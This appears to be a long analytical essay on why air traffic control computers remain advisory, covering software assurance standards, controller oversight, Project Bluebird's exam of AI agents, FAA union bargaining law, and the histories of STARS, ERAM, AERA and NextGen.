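Suppose a program should raise an alert if two aircraft are converging, will pass within 5 miles of each other, and will be less than 1,000 feet apart in altitude. One test in which all three conditions are true can run every statement, which meets the coverage rule for AL3. AL2 also requires a test in which the program should not raise an alert. AL1 requires at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false.

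The extra tests catch mistakes that the others miss. If the programmer typed "or" instead of the last "and", the program would still pass a test with all conditions true and one with all false. But it would fail the AL1 test in which the aircraft are close but not converging, because it would wrongly raise an alert.

Higher levels also require more independence, which Eurocontrol's *Recommendations for A.N.S Software* (2005) defines as verification by someone other than the developer, or by a tool that does the equivalent. DO-178C requires independent verification for 30 of the 71 objectives at its strictest level, but for only 5 of the 62 at the level that matches AL3. Much of the added cost of the strictest level therefore comes from testing more thoroughly and having a second person check the work.

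ED-153, a European standard that replaced the Eurocontrol document in 2009, has four levels, with level 1 the strictest. Like its predecessor, it sets objectives for each level, covering the software's whole life, including how a provider buys, operates and maintains it. The level depends on how severe the worst effect of a software failure could be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect.

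### One resolution, approved or sent directly

Eurocontrol defines an air navigation system as people, procedures and equipment, and the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) uses a similar definition that also includes people. An engineer can therefore treat the controller as a safeguard, like a backup power supply.

In a hypothetical example, a program detects a conflict and chooses a turn to resolve it. In one version, the controller must approve the turn, and in the other, the computer sends it straight to the aircraft by data link. The provider will tolerate one collision caused by the program per billion hours of running a sector. One bad turn in 100 would end in a collision if nobody intervened, since most aircraft sent the wrong way would still miss each other. The calculation excludes TCAS because ICAO forbids designers to rely on it.

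| Arrangement | Bad turns the controller stops | Tolerable rate of bad turns from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | None | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Controller approves | 50% | 1 in 5 million hours |
| Controller approves | 90% | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Controller approves | 99% | 1 in 100,000 hours |

If a controller stops 99 per cent of the bad turns a computer proposes, the computer can make 100 times as many of these mistakes as it could without a controller, for the same risk of collision.

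An assessor would grade a failure of the direct version as catastrophic, which means AL1. For the advisory version, the developer could argue that a bad proposal would normally take up some of the controller's time and reduce the safety margin. If the assessor accepts that as a "major" effect, the program needs only AL3. ED-153 can lead to a similar result because, although the worst effect is still a collision, the approval step makes a software failure less likely to cause one.

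Keeping the tool advisory also reduces assurance work beyond the program that chooses the turn. A version that issued clearances directly would rely on trajectory prediction, radar processing and data link. Engineers would have to bring each of these to the higher assurance level or show that its failure couldn't produce a dangerous clearance. Eurocontrol also wanted developers to prepare site-specific data, such as sector boundaries, as rigorously as the code that uses it. A provider with hundreds of sectors would have a lot of data to check.

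The strictest level of software assurance is expensive but attainable, since flight control software on modern airliners already meets it. A provider would presumably pay for it if letting software issue clearances directly cut fuel use or delays enough. The cost of assurance therefore seems more likely to delay this kind of automation than to prevent it permanently.

An independent program could replace the controller as the safeguard by checking every turn, as the short-range system in Erzberger's design would. If it stopped 99 per cent of the bad turns, the program choosing them would need no more rigorous assurance than the advisory version. The checking program would probably need AL1, but it could be fairly small, because checking one turn is easier than finding the best one. However, someone would have to build it, whereas providers already employ controllers.

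### Does the controller catch the error?

The case for a lower assurance level depends on how many bad proposals the controller stops. If the controller stops half of them, requiring approval only halves the risk, which hardly justifies moving from AL1 to AL3.

Controllers would get very little practice at catching bad proposals. If the computer makes one in 100,000 hours and a controller spends 1,500 hours a year at the screen, the controller would see one about every 67 years, so most would never see one in their careers. But a provider with 100 sectors open around the clock would have about nine a year, and each would reach a controller who had probably never seen one before.

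The controller's check may not be independent either. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared two models for predicting how Boeing 737-800s descend, using a week of real flights. The widely used model was wrong about the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet a minute. The paper's model, trained on local flights, reduced the error to 566. If even the smaller error lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would be off by more than 1,100 feet, which is more than the normal minimum vertical separation. A controller who checked a turn on a display that used the same prediction would see the aircraft as safely separated when they were not.

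The evidence described earlier gives little support for a figure like 99 per cent, since controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study missed far more than 1 per cent of potential conflicts even in moderate traffic. That result may be too pessimistic, though, because noticing a conflict unprompted is harder than checking a particular proposal.

Kent and colleagues propose a display that shows controllers the planned paths and the clearances ready to send, and the program's reasoning only on request. This would avoid overloading controllers, who may also spot a bad path more easily than bad reasoning. They have built a prototype but have not yet tested how well it works with controllers.

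When engineers rely on something to reduce an unacceptable hazard, FAA guidance requires them to make it a requirement and link it to tests. Otherwise, according to the guidance, nobody can determine the remaining risk. By the same logic, a developer who gets a lower assurance level because controllers catch errors should have to measure how many they catch. If they catch too few, the developer would need to raise the assurance level or add another safeguard.

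### Two routes to approval

In the United States, the FAA buys most of the systems its controllers use, runs them and approves them. According to its guidance, no single part of the agency can approve a system alone:

- The programme office decides whether the developer has met the contract.
- The Joint Resources Council decides whether to fund the project.
- The official who accepts the safety risk decides whether the system performs safely enough.
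- The safety and training office makes sure that the system meets all the safety requirements.

Each of the four offices can stop deployment. The FAA sees this as checks and balances among offices with different goals, but it also makes new systems easier to block than to approve. All four offices belong to the organisation that wants the system. A separate office oversees the air traffic organisation's safety work, but it is also part of the FAA.

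In the European Union, the manufacturer used to declare that its equipment complied with the rules, and the provider that installed it issued its own declaration. Regulation 2023/1768 introduced three kinds of approval, which EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* lists as a certificate, a declaration of design compliance and a statement of compliance. The European Commission explained that whether equipment needed a certificate or a declaration would depend partly on how critical it is to safety.

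According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2023), equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft or communicate with pilots needs a certificate. Navigation and surveillance equipment needs a declaration. Flow management and weather systems need only a statement, which the provider can issue itself. Providers must also verify that equipment works properly where they will use it.

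The European categories depend on what the equipment supports, regardless of whether a human approves its output. The regulation's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, singles out air traffic control because that service issues the instructions that keep aircraft apart. A program that proposes turns to a controller would therefore probably need a certificate, just like one that sends them to aircraft. Calling the program advisory might still lower its assurance level, but would not exempt it from outside certification.

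The certificate requirement is too recent to explain why European tools have been advisory for decades, and it is not yet fully in force. Until 13 September 2028, a statement of compliance can still cover equipment that would otherwise need a certificate or a declaration.

### Why learned software fits badly

DO-278A assumes that a developer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A neural network's code is mostly simple arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training. No single number implements a requirement such as keeping aircraft 5 miles apart.

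Coverage tests are also much less useful for a neural network, because one input may run nearly every statement in it. A developer could satisfy the AL3 coverage rule with a single test and learn almost nothing. A reviewer can check a radar's latitude against a map, but has no reference for a number the network learned in training. Reviewers therefore need other evidence, such as whether the training data include enough thunderstorms, radio failures and unusual aircraft, and how the program behaves in situations the data don't cover.

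Regulators have recognised the gap but have not filled it. EASA and the FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer"* (2023) sets out 20 criteria for judging alternatives to the usual standards for aircraft software and electronics. The task force left out machine learning, which it said would need new "learning assurance" concepts. In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring AI, and EASA published guidance for machine learning at its levels 1 and 2. EASA proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.

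In January 2026, Pepper and colleagues wrote that regulators had begun to publish high-level principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but that no detailed standards existed. It is also unclear whether developers who train a program in a simulator should assure the simulator and the program separately or together.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by letting a learned program choose the turns and a conventional one check them. Existing standards would suit the conventional program well, provided it could check everything that matters. It might easily confirm that a turn preserves 5 miles of separation, but it would have more trouble detecting that a turn leaves the next controller with an impossible sequence.

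### Project Bluebird's exam for machines

In Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, instructors examine AI agents much as they examine trainee controllers, so that the assessment doesn't rely only on numerical measures. The agents direct traffic in a "digital twin", a detailed simulator of London's en route airspace that draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The simulator can run the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times normal speed.

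*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam for AI agents based on the five-month course that new NATS controllers take first. Its content comes from the requirements of Britain's aviation regulator. Trainees practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway and then sit unseen exam exercises. The agents did the same. Each completed three 30-minute exam runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report, and a separate assessor gave the final grades. A pass requires "satisfactory" in every competency tested.

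Neither of the two agents tested, Hawk and Falcon, was machine-learned software. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths to find safe and efficient ones.

| Agent and exam date | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
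| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The course teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means that aircraft should stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. The safety grades reflect this standard, so they may seem harsh given that the assessors reported no loss of separation with either agent.

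Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb through another's altitude and plans to turn it away in two minutes. If the radio fails before then, the two aircraft may collide. A safer clearance stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until their paths have crossed. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. None of these led to an actual loss of separation, so a test that counted only such losses would have missed them.

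Hawk's other grades improved because its developers learned from the instructors' comments what to fix. In January, for example, Hawk three times missed the agreed altitude for aircraft leaving the sector. After the developers changed its rules, every aircraft in the August exam left at the agreed altitude. But both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

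Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is fair as a count of competencies, but a trainee with the same grades would fail, and safety is the competency that matters most. Kent and colleagues' agent, Mallard, checks that its plans would stay safe through 15 minutes without communication. This is the right sort of remedy, but Mallard has so far tried only a few of the exercises.

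The grades also depend on who gives them. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs by trainees or agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Instructors agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. That is enough agreement to distinguish a strong candidate from a weak one, but a borderline agent might pass with one instructor and fail with another.

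### What a pass would not prove

Passing this exam admits a human trainee to more advanced training but doesn't qualify them to control real aircraft. The exam covers an hour and a half of simulated traffic, which is far too little to show how often an agent makes rare mistakes.

Carvell and colleagues also left out two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions as text from a fixed list, so they never had to notice a pilot reading back the wrong altitude. They could send several instructions at once, whereas a controller on the radio has to decide which comes first. The agents didn't have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, and the researchers could turn off the simulated wind if an agent couldn't handle it. Each omission is reasonable in an early test, but together they exclude many of the problems that arise in routine operations.

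An examiner can also infer less from a program's exam pass than from a person's. Instructors know from experience how trainees who pass tend to develop, and they can assume that a trainee who handles 30 exercises well will act sensibly in the next one. Nobody has comparable experience with Hawk, which might handle every exercise in the course and then do something absurd when an aircraft flies unusually slowly.

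The exam tests the agent alone. To use Hawk as an advisory tool at a lower assurance level, NATS would need to know whether a controller reviewing Hawk's clearances would have stopped the unsafe one.

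## Union bargaining over new technology

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) bargains on behalf of the FAA's controllers and traffic managers. Even after a new tool has passed every safety review, the law lets the union make the FAA wait to introduce it, but doesn't let the union refuse it. A power to refuse new tools might have explained why computers only advise.

### What the FAA must bargain over

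Federal labour law reserves some decisions for management, including how many people an agency employs and what work it assigns them. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which oversees bargaining in government agencies, reproduces Section 7106 of the law in *The Statute*. Under that section, an agency negotiates over "the technology, methods, and means of performing work" only if it chooses to. The *Labor-Management Relations Glossary* counts telephones, calculators and computer terminals as technology, so a controller's display almost certainly qualifies.

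The agency must still bargain over the procedures for using these rights, and over "appropriate arrangements" for employees harmed as a result. FedSmith (2022), a website about federal employment, gives the example of an agency that reassigns staff. The union can't bargain over the reassignment and so can't block it, but it can seek terms for the employees who have to move.

The table shows how the law would probably treat some union proposals if the FAA decided to let a computer send altitude changes to airliners without a controller's approval.

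| Union's proposal | Must the FAA bargain over it? |
|---|---|
| Cancel the system | No |
| Require a controller to approve each altitude change | Probably not |
| Train controllers before the system starts | Probably |
| Don't discipline controllers for the computer's mistakes | Probably |
| Protect the pay of controllers whose jobs shrink | Yes |

The second proposal would keep the system advisory. The union might present it as an arrangement to protect controllers from blame, but an arrangement is not allowed to interfere excessively with management's rights, and this one would undo the FAA's decision.

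### The power to delay

NATCA and the FAA's *Agreement between the National Air Traffic Controllers Association* (2016) requires the FAA to brief the union on modernisation twice a year. The agency must also normally give 60 days' notice before testing a new system in the field, and again before formally deciding to put it into service. The union can then demand negotiations over the effects on its members. Unless the law or the contract allows an exception, the FAA may not make the change until those negotiations have ended, including any proceedings to break a deadlock.

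The FAA's personnel statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, sets out how a bargaining deadlock is resolved. Federal mediators try first. If they fail, a dispute that arises during the life of a contract, as most disputes about new equipment would, goes to the Federal Service Impasses Panel, which can impose a settlement. A dispute over a new contract goes to three private arbitrators, who have 90 days to issue a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a change but can't block it indefinitely, and federal employees may not strike.

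The contract also entitles controllers harmed by new technology to keep their pay and grade on agreed terms. A controller's pay depends partly on the facility's level, which reflects the volume and complexity of its traffic. Basic pay rises by 6 per cent for each level the facility moves up, within limits. A tool that helps a facility handle more flights could therefore raise its controllers' pay. A computer that separated the aircraft itself might lower it in the long run, because the FAA would have a good argument for changing the formula.

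The union's right to help design new tools is weaker. The contract commits both sides to modernise the system together through workgroups that decide by consensus. NATCA chooses the union members of these workgroups in consultation with the FAA. But neither side can set up a workgroup without the other's agreement.

These terms are still in force. The parties have extended the contract twice, most recently in December 2024, when NATCA (2024) told members that the extension would prevent the loss of existing rights. The contract now runs until 2029, according to a thread on a controllers' forum, *Slate Book Extended Until 2029*.

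### From PATCO to NATCA

An earlier union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), called an illegal strike on 3 August 1981 over pay, hours and retirement. About 13,000 controllers walked out. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who had not. Supervisors, military personnel and controllers who had stayed at work handled a reduced flight schedule. That October, the Federal Labor Relations Authority stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers.

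Controllers had no union until the FLRA certified NATCA in June 1987. According to NATCA's own history, its first contract, for 1989 to 1993, kept some of PATCO's terms, such as immunity for controllers who reported their own errors, and added the right to bargain during a contract. Without that right, the union might have had to wait years to negotiate over a system introduced partway through a contract.

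The FAA had more power over its unions before 2012. If mediation failed, it could send Congress its proposed changes along with the unions' objections, and impose the changes 60 days later. NATCA and the technicians' union asked the Impasses Panel to step in instead, and the dispute reached a federal court in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, objected that "unilaterally imposing an 'agreement' is not negotiating". In June 2006 the FAA imposed its terms on controllers anyway.

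Relations improved after the two sides signed a new contract in 2009. When they signed its successor, NATCA's president said they had spent the previous seven years building a collaborative relationship (NATCA, 2016).

### STARS and the screen that hid aircraft

In September 1996 the FAA hired Raytheon to replace the ageing displays and computers in approach facilities with the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS). The FAA budgeted about $940 million and expected to save time by buying a largely finished commercial product.

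Controllers who tried it in 1997 objected to the display. Opaque windows could cover aircraft on the screen. On-screen menus had replaced the knobs for adjusting the picture, so controllers had to take their attention off the traffic to make a simple change.

The FAA worked with the union to redesign the display. It installed an early version in El Paso and Syracuse around the end of 1999 and the full system in Philadelphia in 2002. By 1999 its cost estimate had risen by $460 million to about $1.4 billion, and the planned completion date had slipped from 2005 to 2008. The controllers' objections account for only part of the increase, because the software also needed much more work than the FAA had expected.

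A window that hides an aircraft is a safety defect, although a critic of the union could say that it held up a badly needed system over knobs and windows. The FAA could have found the defect more cheaply by asking controllers before it chose the product. The union's objections did not concern decision authority, since STARS left separation to the controller both before and after the redesign.

The union stopped opposing STARS once the FAA had fixed it. In June 2026, NATCA named six controllers and three alternates as its experts on the system (NATCA, 2026).

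### ERAM before and after controllers joined

The FAA developed much of ERAM, its en route computer system, while its relations with the union were at their worst, and controllers had little part in the design. Lockheed Martin was supposed to have ERAM running at all 20 centres by the end of 2010, for about $2.1 billion. When the Salt Lake City centre began using it in 2009, it sometimes attached flight data to the wrong aircraft and had trouble handing flights to other facilities, so the centre had to go back to its old computers.

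After the 2009 contract, the FAA included union representatives in testing and in decisions about which faults to fix first. In 2011 it added $330 million to the budget and moved the completion date to 2014. The last centre switched over in March 2015, more than four years behind the original schedule.

Controllers probably helped to rescue ERAM, but the FAA was also spending more money and taking more time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to them. The improvement also doesn't show that the FAA needed the union, since the agency could have asked individual controllers for advice. However, under the present contract, agreements that a workgroup reaches within its remit bind both sides, so the union's chosen representatives can commit it to the result. Testers picked by a manager could find the same faults, but the union could still dispute the outcome.

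### SMART without the union

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART around Washington. The $875 million system recommends changes to routes and schedules. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that NATCA said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" and therefore couldn't speak to the system's effect on the workforce.

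Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National, asked the FAA to suspend SMART. He said he had been told that controllers were neither consulted on its design nor trained to use it before local airports adopted it, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. Nelson reports in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that on 10 November, seven weeks after the launch, the FAA announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its air traffic control centres.

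SMART is mainly for traffic managers, whom NATCA also represents, so the contract's rules on notice and bargaining over effects would presumably apply. Those rules would not have given the union a place on the design team. The FAA has included NATCA in other projects, however. At the same June meeting, the union's board named representatives for a device to prevent runway incursions and for electronic flight strips.

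It is too early to tell whether leaving out the union has made SMART worse. ERAM's most serious faults became obvious only when controllers used it on live traffic. A poor recommendation from SMART should do less harm than a wrong label on an aircraft, because managers can decline it and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

### Does the union have a veto?

The union does not seem to be what keeps computers advisory, since they did not gain authority even when it was absent or weak. Between 1981 and 1987 the FAA had no controllers' union to bargain with, had just lost most of its experienced controllers, and had a research programme, AERA, intended to replace much of their work, but no computer took over separation. In 2006 the FAA imposed its own terms and went on to build ERAM largely without the union, yet ERAM's conflict probe only warns controllers. The FAA also launched SMART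 without the union, and that system only makes recommendations.

Together, these cases are hard to reconcile with a union veto, though none is decisive. Six years is a short time to automate separation, especially with 1980s computers, and SMART was never meant to separate aircraft. The disputes over STARS and ERAM don't fit a veto either, since the FAA eventually installed both systems.

The threat of a dispute might still discourage the FAA from proposing an automatic system at all, which would be hard to detect because there would be no proposal. But the officials who launched SMART without NATCA were evidently not very worried about offending the union, and they still promised that humans would decide. The head of the company that built SMART told KUNR in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the project was "not about automating air traffic control". He was answering public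 fears about AI, which seem a likelier reason for the promise than the union's contract.

The FAA can also offer controllers something in return for accepting change. In October 2026, according to AVweb, NATCA accepted time tracking, new scheduling guidelines and changes to transfers in an agreement that gave controllers a 2.8 per cent pay rise. Congress had made the money conditional on greater efficiency. Giving up authority over separation would be a much bigger concession, and the union might refuse it whatever the FAA offered. But the FAA can legally introduce the technology without the union's consent once it has finished bargaining over the technology's effects.

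### What controllers' organisations ask for

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) wants new technology to "complement and not replace the experience, training, and professional judgment" of controllers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Taken literally, this rules out a computer that separates aircraft on its own, however well it performs. It is one of the few positions in the debate that would make human authority a lasting check on automation. NATCA may not mean it so strictly, since a press statement is not a considered answer to what should happen if a machine proves safer.

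IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, takes a similar view, although it doesn't bargain with employers. Its policy has long been that automation should assist controllers and leave them in control, so the preference for advisory tools is not just a product of American bargaining law. The federation also asks that controllers not be liable when a computer's advice causes a loss of separation, a protection that a change in the law could provide.

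Other countries also have contracts that deal with new technology. The *Collective Agreement between NAV CANADA and the Canadian Air Traffic Control Association*, which ran until March 2017, has an article on technological change. Canadian controllers, who work for a private company rather than a government agency, also still decide how to separate airliners.

Bargaining has affected how American tools look, how controllers learn to use them and sometimes when they arrive. It doesn't explain why the tools are advisory, because in the disputes over STARS, ERAM and SMART the FAA was not trying to give a computer authority over separation. If the FAA tried to do that, the union would have much more at stake and would probably use every delay the law allows. The hardest negotiations would be about jobs. The current contract commits the FAA to avoid or minimise layoffs by hiring fewer people,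 letting others leave and moving surplus staff to vacant posts. Because the FAA is thousands of controllers short, it could automate a good deal of work before having to lay anyone off.

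## Failed programmes and the ownership of air traffic control

The FAA can introduce new technology without the union's consent, but it has often struggled to make the technology work. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *A History of Failure* lists official investigations into the agency's long-delayed modernisation. Some critics want to take air traffic control away from the FAA. The only reason American controllers still separate aircraft may be that the FAA never delivered computers that could do it.

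The FAA's clearest attempt to have computers control air traffic was AERA, a research programme that it eventually cancelled.

### A plan to automate separation

*The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) set out the FAA's case for automation about four months before the controllers' strike. Controllers couldn't coordinate every flight individually, so facilities kept streams of traffic apart with fixed rules. Flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, where they burned 7 to 8 per cent more fuel than they would have at 24,000 to 26,000 feet. On one restricted route in the Northeast, letting the streams mix would have created a potential conflict only 1 per cent of the time. A computer that could deal with those few conflicts would make the restriction unnecessary. But the FAA had already cut the extra fuel use on the New York flights to about 3 per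 cent by changing the rule, without automation.

The computer would plan traffic across several sectors and send clearances by data link or synthetic voice. The controller would become "the manager of AERA" and could intervene at any point. If a centre failed, traffic would automatically thin out to a level controllers could handle, and neighbouring facilities would already have backup clearances to send.

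Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, divided the programme's three phases into six packages.

| Package | What the computer would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predict flight paths and warn of conflicts | Find a solution and issue it |
| AERA 1.02 | Also look further ahead, track moving storms and check metering advice for conflicts | The same |
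| AERA 2.01 | Suggest a general type of manoeuvre | Fill in the details |
| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and send the chosen one by data link | Choose and approve |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one solution and, once approved, send it after a set time | Approve the solution, with a chance to stop the clearance |
| AERA 3 | Resolve routine conflicts and send the clearances | Handle unusual situations and intervene if necessary |

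Decision authority would pass to the computer only in AERA 3. Even then, the controller would keep "the ultimate responsibility" for clearances he or she had not approved. Lipps and Swedish warned that full automation might never be completely achieved.

The aim later became more ambitious. Gary Nelson's memoir of his work at MITRE, *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), describes AERA 3 as an end to human sector controllers, with people supervising the automation instead. About 150 people at MITRE worked on AERA around 1990. One of Nelson's colleagues used linear programming, a method for finding the best choice within fixed limits, to identify the tracks an aircraft could fly without a conflict. Nelson thinks the team had some success persuading the controllers it consulted that supervising would be better than directing traffic minute by minute.

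In its 1985 plan, the FAA expected AERA 1 to be working in 1993, and AERA 2 and 3 by 2000. When Nelson joined the AERA 3 work in 1989, he already doubted that it would meet this schedule.

### The collapse of the Advanced Automation System

The FAA intended to run AERA on the Advanced Automation System, a replacement for the computers and workstations in towers, approach facilities and en route centres. Hilburn, Squires and colleagues report in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)* that the agency proposed in 1982 to finish the system by 1996 for $2.5 billion. By 1994, cost estimates had reached as much as $7 billion, and key parts were up to eight years late.

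Much of this was ordinary mismanagement of a large software project. The design competition between IBM and Hughes took four years. The requirements for the new workstations changed more than 500 times in 1990 alone. As a result, programmers had to rewrite 150,000 lines of code, which cost $242 million, or about $1,600 a line. They also skipped or shortened tests, then wrote new software assuming that the earlier software worked.

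These failures are weak evidence about whether a computer can separate aircraft, because the FAA was still trying to replace the equipment that AERA would run on. The reliability target is more relevant. The FAA wanted the system to work 99.99999 per cent of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. Some people considered this stricter than the target for any system ever built. Controllers can manage without their main computer for much longer than three seconds, so only a computer that separated aircraft without a backup would need to be nearly this reliable.

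Nelson writes that Congress cancelled the system in 1994, but Hilburn and colleagues write that the FAA restructured it, terminating major parts of the contract and turning others into smaller projects. Either way, AERA lost its computers, and work on AERA 3 ended before anyone had tried it on live traffic.

AERA 3 might have failed even with the computers. Nelson admits that the prototypes were not advanced enough to show how human supervisors would work with automated control and traffic management. He calls the idea "ahead of its time", which he considers good for research but not for a system in daily use.

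### Who would have gained

Nelson's team at MITRE predicted that the benefits of the Advanced Automation System would comfortably exceed its costs, even after allowing for overruns. Airlines and other airspace users would benefit from more direct and efficient flights once AERA was running. The team's 1987 cost forecast was well above the FAA's own, and Nelson remembers the later budget figures being very close to the team's forecast.

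Nelson's team, however, judged that the new system would at best leave the FAA's combined staffing and maintenance costs unchanged, before counting the billions needed to build it. The new workstations had more screens and processors to maintain. The agency also planned to merge about 180 approach facilities into roughly 23 large centres, but it paid controllers more at busier facilities, so higher salaries would offset the savings from employing fewer people.

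This was awkward because the FAA had said its modernisation plan would reduce costs to the taxpayer. Nelson believes Congress gave too much weight to the agency's budget and too little to the public benefit. His account is better evidence of who would gain than of how much, because he is recalling a cancellation that outraged him, did not estimate the users' benefits himself, and no longer has all the exact results.

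Lipps and Swedish had expected AERA 1 to provide most of the benefits to airspace users, even though it left every decision to the controller. The later phases were mainly supposed to let each controller handle more traffic. If this was right, airlines could get most of what they wanted without giving a computer any authority. The FAA had little financial reason to go further either, since Nelson's team found no net saving for its budget. These incentives would change if controllers' workload began to limit the number of flights, because the lack of automation would then cause delays for airlines.

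Domogala's *Back To The Future*, an article for the controllers' federation IFATCA, treats Nelson's memoir as a warning to people who want to automate control today. Domogala argues that the planners forgot they would need large approach facilities, staffed by controllers, as backups. Such backups would have reduced the savings, but Nelson describes them as an option he favoured. Domogala also repeats Nelson's finding that the FAA would save no money but leaves out the large benefits to airspace users, which makes the project look much worse than Nelson thought it was.

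Domogala presents AERA as an attempt to replace "pesky and disruptive controllers" after the strike. The FAA's concept paper predates the strike, so the strike can't have been the original reason for AERA, though it may have made the idea more attractive. He argues more convincingly that human backups need to keep their skills and that someone has to be accountable for what the automation does.

### What survived

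By 2011, the only AERA function Nelson knew to be in use was a version of the flight plan conflict probe. The FAA improved ERAM's conflict probe in 2024, according to its *NextGen Annual Report 2024* (2024). In effect, the agency kept much of AERA 1 and dropped the phases in which the computer would propose solutions and then carry them out.

The collapse of the Advanced Automation System can explain why AERA 3 was not running in 2000, but it is a weaker explanation for the years after 2015, when ERAM was working at all 20 en route centres. The FAA could have started adding AERA 2's proposed solutions to the new system, but it did not make them part of the controller's ordinary work.

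### NextGen was late, but it was not AERA

The FAA launched NextGen, its next large modernisation programme, in 2003, promising more capacity, fewer delays and safer, more efficient traffic management by 2025. DOT OIG's *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews* (2025) reports that the FAA had spent over $15 billion by the end of 2024 for about 16 per cent of the expected benefits. The often-quoted $36 billion was an estimate of what the FAA and the airlines would spend together.

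The FAA disputes that this was a bad investment. Gilbert (2025), in *Report Highlights FAA's Hits and Misses on NextGen*, reports that the agency expects $36 billion to $63 billion in benefits by 2040. The FAA's *Performance Reporting and Benefits* counts $13.9 billion between 2010 and 2025, but $8 billion of that is the estimated value of passengers' time. According to FLYING's *DOT's Inspector General Questions FAA's Assumptions on Next Gen*, the inspector general had questioned how the FAA valued this time and called an earlier forecast of $161 billion in benefits by 2030 "overly optimistic". NextGen could eventually repay its cost but still deliver far less than the FAA originally forecast.

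Some tools arrived years late or at fewer places than planned:

- **Electronic flight strips.** These replace the paper strips that tower controllers use to keep track of flights. The DOT OIG found that the FAA had cut the number of sites from 89 to 49 after costs rose by nearly 20 per cent, though it kept the large sites that would provide most of the benefits. Some airports will not get the system until 2030, according to Shepardson (2025), in *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling*.
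- **Data link in cruise.** The FAA missed its September 2021 deadline for equipping all 20 en route centres, and eight were still unfinished in August 2023, as GAO reported. The FAA's *NextGen Final Report 2025* (2025) lists all 20 as operating, with more than 8,000 equipped aircraft.

Neither tool was supposed to separate aircraft. In its final report, the FAA describes the purpose of automation as helping "human operators to manage more information, make better decisions". Some early NextGen planners had imagined computers or aircrews taking over separation in certain airspace, but the main ground systems the FAA installed did not do this. Between 2021 and 2025, the agency tested cockpit displays that help pilots keep their distance from the aircraft ahead. These displays shift some of the work from controllers to pilots rather than to a ground computer.

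If the FAA had finished these tools on time, controllers would have had better information sooner, but they would still have chosen each turn. The delays explain why some towers still use paper, but the electronic replacement also leaves clearances to the controller, so the delays don't explain why automation has remained advisory.

Past failures may still have made the FAA less ambitious. DOT OIG (2016) describes how the agency began buying large systems in segments to reduce the risk of delays and overspending. That is sensible after a project like the Advanced Automation System, but a programme of small improvements can go on for decades without anyone having to decide whether computers should separate aircraft. The goals of the present $31.5 billion overhaul again include replacing old radars, merging facilities and finishing existing programmes (Behm, 2026, in *Oversight of Department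 of Transportation Programs and Activities*).

### Providers outside the civil service

Several countries have handed air traffic control to companies. Most of these companies charge airlines for their services and can borrow to pay for equipment, while the FAA depends heavily on money that Congress approves each year. A company can therefore plan a ten-year project more easily. A company could also recover the cost of automation from the airlines that benefit, which would have addressed the problem Nelson's team found. If tools stayed advisory because the FAA is a government agency, these companies should have given computers more authority.

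| Provider | Ownership | Examples of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| NAV CANADA | Private non-profit company since 1996 | Electronic flight strips from around 2000 |
| NATS, Britain | Public–private partnership since 2001 | iFACTS in 2011; remote tower for London City Airport in 2021 |
| DFS, Germany | State-owned company since 1993 | Remote tower for Saarbrücken in 2018 |
| Skyguide, Switzerland | Company owned almost entirely by the Swiss state | En route control without paper strips in the 2010s |
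| FAA, United States | Government agency | Conflict probe at all en route centres by about 2006; electronic strips in towers still incomplete in 2026 |

The companies were well ahead of the FAA on electronic strips in towers, but the FAA had a conflict probe in wide use several years before NATS introduced iFACTS. Private or commercial ownership therefore doesn't make a provider faster at everything.

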